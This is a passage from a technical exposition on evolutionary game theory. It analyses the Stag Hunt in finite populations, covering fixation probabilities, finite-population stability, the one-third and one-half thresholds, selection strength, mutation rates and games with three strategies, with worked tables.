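Hare does best in the smallest groups because of spite. With two hunters, one of each type, the stag hunter gets 1.8 and the hare hunter gets 2.2. With three hunters, a lone stag hunter gets 1.8 and the two hare hunters average 2.1. If two of the three hunt stag, Stag leads by 2.35 to 2.2, but this lead is too small to make up for the lone stag hunter's disadvantage.

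With four hunters, all-Stag becomes safe too. If one hunter switches to Hare, each of the other three is still paired with another Stag hunter two times out of three. Their average payoff is 2.53, more than the 2.2 that the hunter who switched gets.

A larger population helps Stag by lowering the share of stag hunters needed for Stag to earn more than Hare. Because players cannot hunt with themselves, that share must exceed 2/9 + 1/N in a group of N. The threshold is 47 per cent in a group of four, 33 per cent in a group of nine and 26 per cent in a group of 30. Selection therefore opposes Stag for a smaller part of its spread through a larger group.

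The last switch happens because the number of stag hunters needed for Stag to do better than Hare keeps rising as the population grows, even though it falls as a share of the population. Stag does as well as Hare with three stag hunters in a population of nine, but needs eight in a population of 30 and 24 in a population of 100 to do better. Selection opposes every increase in stag hunters up to that point, so Stag's chance of taking over falls exponentially with population size and eventually drops below 1/N.

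Taylor and colleagues also describe a game in which spite matters at every population size. Generous players give each partner 3 and stingy players give 1, at no cost to themselves. In an infinite population, both types do equally well. In a population of N players, a generous player has one fewer generous partner than a stingy player has, so a single generous mutant takes over with probability 1/(2N), half the neutral value, however large N is. The Stag Hunt's payoffs are not tied in this way, so the effect of spite there shrinks as the population grows.

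### The smallest group that favours Stag

The upper limit on N disappears if selection becomes weak enough as the population grows, but a lower limit remains. In the running example with very small w, solving Nowak and colleagues' finite-population condition for N gives

N > (10 − 3h)/(5 − 3h)

for h below 5/3. If h = 1, the right-hand side is 3.5, so selection favours a lone stag hunter in groups of four or more. The minimum rises quickly as h approaches 5/3, to 12 hunters for h = 1.5 and 27 for h = 1.6. For h = 2 and h = 3, no group is large enough.

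### Evolutionary stability with N players

Nowak and colleagues used the same condition to redefine evolutionary stability. In a population of N, a resident strategy is an ESS_N if it meets two requirements:

- A single mutant has lower fitness than the residents.
- The mutant's chance of taking over, ρ, is below 1/N.

For Hare as the resident strategy under weak selection, the requirements are

- b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2),
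- a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

Exchanging a with d and b with c gives the requirements for Stag. In the running example, the results are as follows:

| Value of a hare, h | Hare is an ESS_N | Stag is an ESS_N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N = 2 or 3 | N = 3 or more |
| 2 | Every N | N = 4 or more |
| 3 | Every N | N = 12 or more |

Stag and Hare are both ordinary ESSs for all three values of h, but the ordinary definition ignores the chance that a few mutants become numerous enough to do better than the residents. For h = 1, in populations of four or more, Stag's advantage when common outweighs its disadvantage when rare. Hare therefore meets the first requirement for an ESS_N, that a lone mutant earns less than the residents, but not the second, that the mutant's chance of taking over is below 1/N. Stag fails in small populations because of spite, meaning that a deserter lowers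 his own payoff but lowers the remaining stag hunters' payoffs more. For h = 3, a lone deserter earns less than the remaining stag hunters in populations of four or more, but his chance of taking over is below 1/N only in populations of 12 or more.

In large populations, every ESS_N is also an ordinary ESS, but some ordinary ESSs are not ESS_N. In small populations, a strategy can be either one without being the other. Nowak and colleagues give an example with two strategies that are both ordinary ESSs. Only the first is an ESS_N in populations of up to 12 players, both are in populations of 13 to 52, and only the second is in populations of 53 or more.

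Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, proved that no population size is large enough to ensure that only the first step of an invasion matters in every game. They studied games in which group members choose how much to contribute to a shared benefit. For every population size N, they found benefits and costs for which selection opposes the first step but favours the takeover, even if mutants contribute almost exactly as much as residents. In some of these games, whether a strategy is an ESS_N depends on how fitness translates into births and deaths, no matter how large the population is.

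In a Stag Hunt where a hare is worth h = 1 and the intensity of selection is w = 0.1, a lone stag hunter in a large population gains a companion before his strategy disappears with probability 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent. If a shared stag is valuable enough, two stag hunters are almost certain to spread their strategy to everyone else. A lone stag hunter's strategy then takes over nearly half the time, even among a million hare hunters. For any fixed value of a stag, however, his chance tends to zero as the population grows.

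Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, applied ESS_N to ways of making decisions. Their "procedurally rational" players imagine trying each action once against a partner drawn according to their beliefs, and choose whichever does better. Their fully rational players maximise expected payoff. Two procedurally rational players almost always end up cooperating, while two fully rational players may settle on either equilibrium, depending on their initial beliefs. Bairagya and Chakraborty concluded that procedural rationality is an ESS_N against full rationality in a population of any size.

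The result depends on an unusual payoff assumption. Bairagya and Chakraborty argue that people care about their reputations and would rather be cheated than cheat, so a hunter who deserts his partner gets the lowest payoff in the game. Two hare hunters then do better than a deserter, which violates the condition c ≥ d in the definition of a Stag Hunt. Cooperation is also risk-dominant for all the payoffs they allow, so the model does not cover games with payoffs like h = 3, in which Hare is risk-dominant.

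### From individual hunters to the replicator equation

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) derived the replicator equation from the behaviour of individuals and tracked the randomness that the equation leaves out.

In one step of the Moran process, the share of stag hunters, x, rises by 1/N, falls by 1/N or stays the same. In a large population, the probabilities are

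- x(1 − x)f/m for a rise,
- x(1 − x)g/m for a fall,

where f is the fitness of Stag, g the fitness of Hare and m the average fitness. The expected change in one step is the difference between these probabilities, divided by N. A generation consists of N steps, so the expected change per generation is x(1 − x)(f − g)/m. For small w, m is close to 1 and f − g is w(5x − h), which gives

w·x(1 − x)(5x − h).

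This is the replicator equation with strength of selection w.

The same probabilities determine the randomness. Under weak selection, a rise and a fall each have a probability of about x(1 − x), and each changes the share by 1/N. The variance is therefore about 2x(1 − x)/N² per step, or 2x(1 − x)/N per generation. Adding the two parts gives

dx = w·x(1 − x)(5x − h)dt + √(2x(1 − x)/N)dW,

where dW stands for independent random pushes, as in Foster and Young's model.

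Foster and Young chose the noise level independently of the population size. Here the population size N determines the noise level, and the noise disappears at x = 0 and x = 1, where only a mutation can bring back the missing strategy.

Selection and chance scale differently with N. Suppose that h = 1, w = 0.1 and 10 per cent of the population hunt stag. Stag is below its barrier, so selection reduces the number of stag hunters:

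| Population size | Expected loss of stag hunters per generation | Typical random change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,500 | 420 |

Chance largely hides the effect of selection in a population of 100, but in a population of a million the loss is nearly certain.

Traulsen and colleagues also examined a pairwise comparison process in which the probability of copying rises in proportion to the payoff difference. In the limit of large N, this process leads to the standard replicator equation. For stronger selection, the Moran process leads to an "adjusted" version, divided by average fitness. In the Stag Hunt, the two equations have the same barrier and end points and differ only in speed. In some games between two separate populations, which equation is used changes which states are stable.

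In Prisoner's Dilemma simulations averaged over a million runs, the difference from the corresponding deterministic equation shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the population size. A Stag Hunt is harder to predict because a small random change near the barrier between its two equilibria can determine which one the population reaches.

### What Nw measures

The equation with noise also gives a simple formula for the chance of a takeover. Let φ(x) be the chance that Stag takes over from a starting share x. On average, this chance must stay the same from one moment to the next, so

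w·x(1 − x)(5x − h)φ′(x) + [x(1 − x)/N]φ″(x) = 0.

The factor x(1 − x) cancels, and φ′(x) is proportional to e^(Nw(hx − 5x²/2)). Since φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, dividing the integral from 0 to x by the integral from 0 to 1 gives φ(x). A single mutant starts at x = 1/N, so

Nρ ≈ 1/∫₀¹ e^(Nw(hx − 5x²/2)) dx.

Population size N and selection strength w now appear only as their product, Nw. Selection takes roughly 1/w generations to change the population noticeably, while chance alone takes roughly N generations to remove one of the strategies. Nw is the second time divided by the first, so chance dominates when Nw is well below 1 and selection dominates when it is well above 1.

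The formula gives these values of Nρ for a lone stag hunter:

| Nw | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.04 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

For h = 1, selection favours a lone stag hunter until Nw reaches about 12, which means about 1,200 hunters when w = 0.01 and 12,000 when w = 0.001. For stronger selection, w = 0.1, the exact formula shows that selection favours a lone stag hunter in populations of 4 to about 105. Within such a range, Stag's advantage over a neutral mutant is greatest at an intermediate population size.

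The table also shows why the answer can depend on whether N grows first or w shrinks first. If N grows while w stays fixed, Nw increases without limit and Nρ falls to zero in every column. If w shrinks while N stays fixed, which is the case the one-third law describes, Nw approaches zero and Nρ approaches 1, from above for h = 1 and from below for h = 2 and h = 3.

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, gave precise definitions of the two orders and proved the results. If w becomes small first, then

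ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d).

The last term is positive if the game satisfies the one-third law. If N becomes large first, ρ tends to zero in every Stag Hunt, and selection never favours a lone stag hunter over a neutral mutant. This follows from the exact formula for ρ. While stag hunters are very rare, Hare is fitter by a fixed ratio, so the terms in the formula's denominator grow almost geometrically. A larger population adds more of these growing terms, so their sum increases without limit.

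The choice of order does not affect a comparison of the two strategies' chances. Sample and Allen proved that a lone stag hunter has a better chance than a lone hare hunter if a + b > c + d, whichever limit comes first. For small w, the ratio of the two chances is approximately

e^(Nw(5/2 − h)).

It is above 1 for every h below 2.5, and Nw affects only the size of the difference. The threshold of one half in this comparison is therefore more robust than the threshold of one third in the comparison with a neutral mutant.

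### How long a population stays at all-Hare

To escape from all-Hare, a population must climb to the barrier against selection. The exponent hx − 5x²/2 measures the accumulated disadvantage. It reaches its maximum at the barrier, x = h/5, where it equals h²/10. When Nw is large, the average number of attempts needed to escape therefore grows roughly like

e^(Nwh²/10).

From all-Stag, the corresponding expression is e^(Nw(5 − h)²/10). At a fixed strength of selection, both expressions grow exponentially with the number of hunters, and the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger exponent. Waiting times followed a similar pattern in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, but there the population had to cross the whole barrier by mutation. In the Moran process, one mutation is enough to begin a crossing, and chance in reproduction must then carry the population over the rest of the barrier.

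A larger population produces more mutants, which shortens the wait. If each offspring switches strategy with probability u, a population of hare hunters produces an average of Nu stag hunters per generation. When mutations are rare, the average wait for a successful one is

1/(Nuρ)

generations. For a neutral strategy, ρ is 1/N, so the wait is 1/u in a population of any size. Nρ thus also measures how fast Stag replaces Hare compared with a neutral strategy. For h = 2, w = 0.01 and one mutation per million births, the approximate waits are as follows:

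| Population size | Nw | Generations to leave all-Hare | Generations to leave all-Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 million | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 million | 2.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10²² | 10⁴³ |

A population of 100 hunters leaves all-Hare almost as readily as it would under neutral drift. With 10,000, all-Stag is overwhelmingly favoured in the long run, but a population that starts at all-Hare will in practice stay there.

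### When the replicator equation is a good guide

In a finite population without further mutation, Chalub and Souza found in 2014 that a smooth curve replaces the replicator equation's sharp division at the barrier. When selection dominates and the barrier is not too close to 0 or 1, the chance that Stag takes over follows the cumulative curve of a normal distribution centred on the barrier. In the running example with small w, its standard deviation is

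1/√(5Nw).

For h = 2, the barrier is 40 per cent, and Stag's chances from three starting points are as follows:

| Nw | Start at 30% Stag | Start at 40% Stag | Start at 50% Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no selection) | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 31% | 43% | 56% |
| 10 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 50% | 98.7% |
| Replicator equation | 0% | Stays at 40% | 100% |

The equation is therefore reliable if the population starts at least two or three standard deviations from the barrier. With w = 0.01, the standard deviation is 4.5 percentage points for 10,000 hunters and less than half a point for a million. A population of a million can still be unpredictable if w is one in a million, because Nw is then only 1.

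In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2026, first released in December 2025), Chalub and Souza asked which games allow this kind of agreement. They let w shrink as N grows, but more slowly than 1/N, so that Nw still increases without limit. The two models are compatible if, in this limit, the fixation probabilities in the Moran process divide the starting points into the same groups as the replicator equation does.

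Two-player coordination games, including the Stag Hunt, always pass this test. In the limit, Stag's chance is 0 from any start below the barrier, one half from a start exactly at it, and 1 from any start above it. Games in which one strategy always does better also pass.

For games in which two strategies coexist, the replicator equation is usually incompatible with models of finite populations. The equation predicts a stable mixture, but without mutation a finite population eventually loses one of the types. Chalub and Souza proved that the models are compatible only if the mixture is exactly half and half. Otherwise, the type that is more common in the mixture is almost certain to take over eventually. The population may first stay near the mixture for thousands of generations, as the equation predicts, because the time to fixation grows exponentially with N.

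For the Stag Hunt without mutation, the equation correctly predicts the final outcome, but it cannot be used to assess a lone mutant. As N grows, a single stag hunter's share of the population, 1/N, approaches zero, and so does his chance of taking over. The limit is the same whether that chance is above or below 1/N, so the 2026 result is consistent with the one-third law and with Hare failing to be an ESS_N for h = 1.

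If mutations keep occurring, the equation is reliable only for a limited time. With h = 2 and w = 0.01, selection takes about 270 generations to reduce the share of stag hunters from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. In the population of 10,000, the equation then remains reliable until the next escape, some 10²² generations later. In the population of 100, it is unreliable from the start, because Stag takes over in 31 per cent of cases.

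Mutation can also change the mix of strategies in a large population between escapes. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, extended the equation with noise to include mutation. They found that, without selection, there is a critical mutation rate of 1/(N + 2). The population usually contains a mixture of strategies above this rate and only one strategy below it. A fixed mutation rate can therefore be below the critical value for a small population and above it for a large one. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of 50 spent most of its time at or near complete defection, while a population of 10,000 stayed close to a mixture with 14 per cent cooperators.

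A large population of hare hunters likewise always contains a few stag hunters. If w = 0.1, h = 2 and one birth in a thousand is a mutation, selection and mutation balance when about half a per cent of the population hunts stag. A population of 100 therefore usually has no stag hunters, while one of 100,000 has about 500. Their share stays far below the 40 per cent that Stag needs to spread.

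## How strength of selection changes the outcome, 2005 to the present

In the Moran process, the selection intensity w cannot exceed 1, and even at 1 chance plays a large part in who reproduces. People, by contrast, may copy a neighbour who earns more almost every time. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) studied a process that covers the whole range, from pure chance to copying only those who earn more. This range makes it possible to check which conclusions about the Stag Hunt depend on weak selection.

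### Pairwise comparison

Their process is pairwise comparison with the copying probability used earlier, 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is the other's payoff minus one's own. Physicists call this the Fermi function, and in physics β is the inverse of temperature: the hotter the system, the more random its behaviour. For imitation, β has the following effects:

- If β = 0, copying is a coin toss and payoffs have no effect.
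- If β is small, the probability is about 1/2 + βD/4. Payoffs slightly tilt the coin, as they do in the Moran process with small w, and the one-third law holds.
- As β grows without limit, the individual always copies someone who earns more, however little, and never copies someone who earns less. The timing of each change is still random, but its direction is not.

Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only in relation to the payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues add up each player's payoffs over all partners, while the calculations below use averages. In a population of 20, each player has 19 partners, so their β of 0.1 is equivalent to 1.9 here. *Adaptations to infer fitness interdependence promote the evolution of cooperation*, which also uses average payoffs, calls β = 1 "moderately strong selection". With h = 2 and β = 1, a hare hunter who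 looks at a lone stag hunter copies him 12 per cent of the time, and the stag hunter copies a hare hunter 88 per cent of the time.

In an infinite population, pairwise comparison gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(5x − h)/2].

Because tanh has the same sign as its argument, the invasion barrier is h/5 for every β, and β affects only the speed, as w does in the replicator equation.

In a finite population, β also affects the odds. With 20 hunters and h = 2, Stag earns more than Hare once there are at least nine stag hunters. The chance that Stag takes over from three starting points is as follows:

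| Stag hunters at the start | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 16% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 8 | 40% | 43% | 38% | 0% |
| 12 | 60% | 71% | 96% | 100% |

Eight stag hunters earn slightly less than the hare hunters, but at β = 0.1 their strategy is still more likely to take over than a neutral strategy would be, because gaining one more stag hunter by chance is enough for selection to favour them. As β grows, that chance gain becomes less likely. Traulsen and colleagues found that stronger selection also made the change from low to high chances of taking over more abrupt in a Stag Hunt with 20 players. In the Moran process, however, this change remained gradual even at w = 1.

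### How a population divides its time

If mutations are equally common in both directions, and so rare that each mutant's strategy disappears or takes over before the next mutant appears, the population is nearly always all-Hare or all-Stag and occasionally switches between them. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, worked out the long-run share of time the population spends in each state for a wide class of imitation rules. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof that covers more rules.

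Let s be the share of time at all-Stag, and let u be the rate at which mutants appear. Write ρ(Stag) for the chance that one stag hunter takes over a population of hare hunters, and ρ(Hare) for the reverse. Switches to all-Stag occur at the rate (1 − s) × u × ρ(Stag), and switches back occur at the rate s × u × ρ(Hare). In the long run the two rates must be equal, so

s = ρ(Stag)/[ρ(Stag) + ρ(Hare)].

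One mutation can be enough to move the population out of either equilibrium, so the mutation rate cancels when the equilibria's long-run shares are calculated. Both therefore keep a positive share as mutations become rarer. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, by contrast, one equilibrium's share usually goes to zero.

The ratio of the two chances has a simple form. As in the Moran process, ρ(Hare) equals ρ(Stag) times the product of all N − 1 ratios of falls to rises, and Traulsen and Hauert multiply these out for pairwise comparison. With A(z) again standing for Stag's payoff advantage when there are z stag hunters, the result is

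ρ(Stag)/ρ(Hare) = e^(β[A(1) + A(2) + … + A(N − 1)]).

Adding up the payoff advantages gives

ρ(Stag)/ρ(Hare) = exp{(β/2)[a(N − 2) + bN − cN − d(N − 2)]}.

If the square bracket is positive, the population spends more time at all-Stag than at all-Hare. Kandori, Mailath and Rob found the same condition by counting mutations. The strength of selection, β, multiplies the bracket and so cannot change its sign. In a large population the sign depends only on whether a + b exceeds c + d, so the population spends more time at the risk-dominant strategy for every β above zero.

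In the running example the bracket is (5 − 2h)N − 2(5 − h), or N − 6 for h = 2. At β = 0.1, the share of time at all-Stag is as follows:

| Number of hunters | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 20 | 93% | 67% | 23% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.5% |

Since β and the bracket multiply each other, weak selection in a large population can be as decisive as strong selection in a small one. Strong selection also makes every switch rarer, as the figures for 20 hunters and h = 2 show:

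| β | Chance that one stag hunter takes over | Chance that one hare hunter takes over | Time at all-Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 30 million | 99.9% |

A population of hare hunters needs an average of about 32 stag-hunting mutants before one takes over when β = 0.1, and about 27,000 when β = 1. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, therefore caution that the long-run shares can take a very long time to emerge under strong selection. If β grows without limit, a lone mutant always fails in this game, and the population once again needs a group of mutants to leave an equilibrium.

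Unequal mutation rates also change how much time the population spends at all-Stag and all-Hare. If hare hunters try Stag ten times as often as stag hunters try Hare, the ratio of time at all-Stag to time at all-Hare is ten times larger than with equal rates. For h = 3 and β = 0.1, this raises the time at all-Stag from 23 to 75 per cent with 20 hunters, but only from 0.5 to 5 per cent with 100. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) shows that, in the Moran process, payoffs outweigh any fixed ratio of mutation rates once the population is large enough. Bergin and Lipman's objection to uniform mutation is therefore strongest in small groups, or where the ratio grows as mutations become rarer.

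### Why one half and not one third

With 20 hunters, h = 2 and β = 0.1, a lone mutant of either type is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. The population still spends two thirds of its time at all-Stag, because selection opposes a takeover by Hare more strongly than one by Stag.

Both thresholds come from the same list of payoff advantages, A(1) to A(N − 1), with different weights. With β in place of w, the approximation behind the one-third law is

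ρ(Stag) ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × [(N − 1)A(1) + (N − 2)A(2) + … + A(N − 1)].

An invasion by Hare starts at the other end, which reverses the weights, and Hare's advantage is −A(z). Its chance is therefore

ρ(Hare) ≈ 1/N − (β/N²) × [A(1) + 2A(2) + … + (N − 1)A(N − 1)].

Subtracting the second expression from the first adds the weights. A state with z stag hunters has weight N − z in one and z in the other, which makes N in every state. The difference is then

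ρ(Stag) − ρ(Hare) ≈ (β/N) × [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(N − 1)].

Stag comes out ahead in a large population if its average advantage is positive, with all possible shares of Stag players weighted equally, which means that the barrier is below one half. The one-third law compares a single invasion with neutral drift, and it gives more weight to the invasion's early stages. The long-run outcome depends on invasions in both directions, so the biases towards the early stages cancel out.

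In a finite population, the threshold is slightly below one half only because individuals do not play against themselves. Antal and colleagues show that if self-play were allowed, the condition would be exactly a + b > c + d for every population size N.

### Strong selection in the Moran process

The Moran process favours the risk-dominant equilibrium when selection is weak. Fudenberg and colleagues found that under strong selection it can favour the other equilibrium, even in a large population.

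In this process the ratio of rises to falls is f(z)/g, Stag's fitness divided by Hare's, and therefore

ρ(Stag)/ρ(Hare) = f(1)/g × f(2)/g × … × f(N − 1)/g.

The logarithm of this product is a sum, which in a large population is approximately N times the integral of ln(f/g) over all shares of stag hunters.

If w = 1, fitness equals payoff. A lone stag hunter in the running example would then have a fitness of 0 and could never reproduce, so suppose that everyone gets 1 extra. Stag's fitness becomes 1 + 5x and Hare's becomes 1 + h. All-Stag wins if

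∫₀¹ ln(1 + 5x) dx > ln(1 + h).

The left side is (6 ln 6)/5 − 1, or about 1.150. All-Stag therefore wins only if h is below about 2.16, whereas Stag is risk-dominant up to h = 2.5.

Multiplying ratios amounts to comparing geometric averages, and a geometric average is lower than the ordinary average when the values vary. Stag's fitness runs from 1 to 6, so its geometric average, 3.16, is below its ordinary average, 3.5. Hare's fitness is the same in every state, so its two averages are equal.

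For example, suppose that h = 2.3, which makes Stag both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Near all-Hare, a stag hunter has a fitness of 1 and a hare hunter has 3.3. Near all-Stag, a stag hunter has 6 and a hare hunter still has 3.3. Stag's lead of 2.7 near all-Stag is larger than its deficit of 2.3 near all-Hare, but the Moran process depends on fitness ratios. Hare hunters are 3.3 times as fit as stag hunters near all-Hare, while stag hunters are only 1.8 times as fit as hare hunters near all-Stag. With 100 hunters, the population spends about 0.5 per cent of its time at all-Stag. Under pairwise comparison, it would spend more than half its time there at any β above zero, and 85 per cent at β = 0.1.

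The extra payoff of 1 affects the result because it makes the ratios less extreme. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number would have no effect at w = 1. A smaller w works like a larger extra payoff: the original payoffs with w = 0.5 give everyone exactly half the fitness in the example above, so the threshold is again 2.16. For other values of w and the original payoffs, a large population favours all-Stag if h is below these values:

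| Strength of selection, w | Highest h at which all-Stag wins |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.49 |
| 0.1 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.94 |

Strong selection in the Moran process also raises the population size above which selection favours Stag. With h = 2 and w = 0.5, a population must have at least 19 hunters to spend more time in all-Stag than in all-Hare, compared with seven under pairwise comparison.

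In 2010, Wu and colleagues explained the difference between the two processes by expanding the fixation probability in powers of β. To first order, both processes respond only to payoff differences. To second order, all smooth pairwise comparison rules that obey the one-third law still agree once β is rescaled. In the Moran process, the second-order term also depends on the payoffs themselves and on the function that converts payoff into fitness. This extra dependence vanishes if fitness is an exponential function of payoff, e^(w × payoff), because the fitness ratio then depends only on the payoff difference. Antal and colleagues show that in this case the ordinary condition for long-run shares holds at any strength of selection.

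### Two kinds of imitation with the same replicator equation

Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, give a test that covers both processes. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that Stag gains a player to the probability that it loses one, and averages this over every share x of Stag players. If the average is positive, all-Stag wins in a large population with rare mutations.

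For pairwise comparison, the logarithm is β(5x − h) and its average is β(2.5 − h), which gives the threshold of one half. Other rules give the same threshold if they respond only to the payoff difference and treat the two strategies alike. Many plausible rules do not meet this condition. For example, a person may look only at others' payoffs and copy those who are doing well, or look only at his own payoff and copy others when he is doing badly.

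In *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, Sandholm compares these two motives. In the running example, both of his rules could involve a hunter looking at a random member of the population.

- Under imitation of success, he copies the other with a probability proportional to the other's payoff plus 1.
- Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, he copies the other with a probability proportional to 6 minus his own payoff.

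Stag's expected gain is proportional to x(1 − x)[(5x + 1) − (h + 1)] under the first rule and x(1 − x)[(6 − h) − (6 − 5x)] under the second. Both simplify to x(1 − x)(5x − h), the replicator equation. Large populations therefore behave alike under the two rules over a limited time.

In the long run they can settle on different equilibria. Imitation of success gives the same fitness ratios as the Moran example, so all-Stag wins if h is below 2.16. Under dissatisfaction, all-Stag wins if

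ln(6 − h) > ∫₀¹ ln(6 − 5x) dx.

The right side is again 1.150, so the threshold is h = 2.84. If a hare is worth between 2.16 and 2.84, players who imitate success spend nearly all their time at all-Hare, while those who imitate out of dissatisfaction spend nearly all theirs at all-Stag. The replicator equation depends on the difference between the probabilities of gaining and losing a player, but the long-run shares of time depend on their ratio. When dissatisfaction drives imitation, successful stag hunters rarely switch, which makes all-Stag hard to leave. The same effect made all-Stag the long-run outcome at h = 3 in one version of Binmore and Samuelson's model.

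Sandholm also studied players who choose a noisy best reply instead of copying someone. In two-player games like the running example, every such rule he considered favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. This agreement depends on payoffs being linear in x. Suppose hunting stag yields sx², as it would if two other hunters both had to help, and hunting hare yields 2. With uniform mistakes, all-Stag is favoured if s is above 8, because the barrier is then below one half. The threshold falls to 6 if players use the Fermi function to choose their reply, and to about 5.4 if they misjudge payoffs by normally distributed errors.

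### Frequent mutation

All these long-run shares assume rare mutation. Antal and colleagues take this to mean a mutation probability far below 1/N² at each step, which is far below one in 10,000 for a population of 100. People try new behaviour much more often than that, and when they do, the population is rarely unanimous. The average share of the population that hunts stag over time is then a more useful measure.

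Antal and colleagues proved that the condition for Stag to be more common than Hare is the same at every mutation rate, if mutations are equally likely in both directions. The proof uses symmetry. With six hunters and h = 2, Stag's advantage is −2 when there is one stag hunter, then −1, 0, 1 and 2 as the number rises to five. Swapping the names of the two strategies leaves this list unchanged, so the population must spend as much time with one stag hunter as with five, and as much with two as with four. Stag's average share is therefore exactly one half at any β and mutation rate. Raising a or b from this balance makes Stag more common, and raising c or d makes Hare more common.

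The argument holds only if a player's payoff is a sum or average over separate partners and the updating rule depends only on the payoff difference. When fitness increases linearly with payoff, the Moran process meets the second condition only under weak selection.

Mutation does change the size of Stag's lead. With ten hunters, h = 2 and β = 1, the averages are as follows:

| Probability that a revising hunter picks a strategy at random | Average share of stag hunters |
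|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 53% |

Frequent experiments pull the population towards an even mixture, where Stag's advantage is small.

### Three or more strategies

Under pairwise comparison, neither the selection strength β nor the mutation rate can change which of two strategies is more common, but this is not guaranteed when there are three.

Fudenberg and Imhof showed that when mutations are rare, it is enough to list the states in which everyone plays the same strategy and calculate the chance that a single mutant turns one into another, however many strategies there are. With three strategies, the population then changes through competition between two at a time, which can give a different result from competition among all three.

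Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues give an example with three languages. Speakers of the first get a payoff of 10 from each other and 1 from anyone else. Speakers of the second and third get less among themselves, 9 and 8 respectively, but the two groups understand each other well and get 7 or 8 when they meet. Under the replicator equation, the second language has the largest basin of attraction, with 35 per cent of all starting points, and the first has the smallest, with 31 per cent. In the Moran process with rare mutations, a large population nearly always speaks the first language, because being understood by speakers of the third language doesn't help the second when only the first and second are competing, and likewise for the third.

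Changing the mutation rate can also reverse a result. In *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) studied large populations under weak selection. They defined a strategy as favoured by selection if its average share of the population is above 1/n, where n is the number of strategies. If mutations are rare, a strategy needs to do well in its separate contests with the other strategies. If mutations are frequent, all strategies are about equally common, and a strategy needs an above-average payoff in that mixture. At intermediate rates, the condition combines the two measures by multiplying the second by the population size N times the mutation probability and adding it to the first.

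In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose that cooperating in a round lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises his partner's by 1.3, and that each game lasts ten rounds. Tit-for-tat and constant defection then form a Stag Hunt in which tit-for-tat is risk-dominant. The third strategy is unconditional cooperation. If mutations are rare, selection favours tit-for-tat, which gains from its contests with defectors and ties with unconditional cooperators. If all three strategies are equally common, defectors profit from the unconditional cooperators, and tit-for-tat earns 1.67 on average, just below the population's average of 1.70. Combining the two measures shows that selection favours tit-for-tat if fewer than seven offspring per generation mutate and opposes it if more do. With only two strategies, the measure for equally common strategies is always half the measure for rare mutations,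 so the mutation rate cannot change which strategy selection favours.

Antal, Traulsen and colleagues found that the average share of unconditional cooperators never exceeds one third when mutations are rare. Frequent mutations can raise it above one third, but in a ten-round game this requires the benefit of cooperation to be more than 4.33 times its cost. Even then, tit-for-tat remains more common.

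Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, asked whether the strength of selection can change the ranking of strategies. They confirmed that it cannot in two-player games with two strategies, under any pairwise comparison rule. They also proved that with three strategies, for any selection strength β and a large enough population, there is a game in which two strategies swap ranks at exactly that β. In some of these games, all three strategies are equally common under both very weak and very strong selection, so studying only those extremes would not reveal the swap.

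Wu, García and colleagues drew payoffs at random and found that, in about a quarter of games with three strategies, changing the strength of selection altered the ranking of strategies by frequency at least once. The proportion rose quickly as they added strategies and approached 100% when there were many. In one of their examples, a game about contributing to a common fund, players can cooperate, defect, or cooperate and pay to punish defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors are the most common at moderate strength. A result derived for weak selection therefore needs checking at other strengths whenever players have more than two strategies.

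### Fifteen players and several update rules

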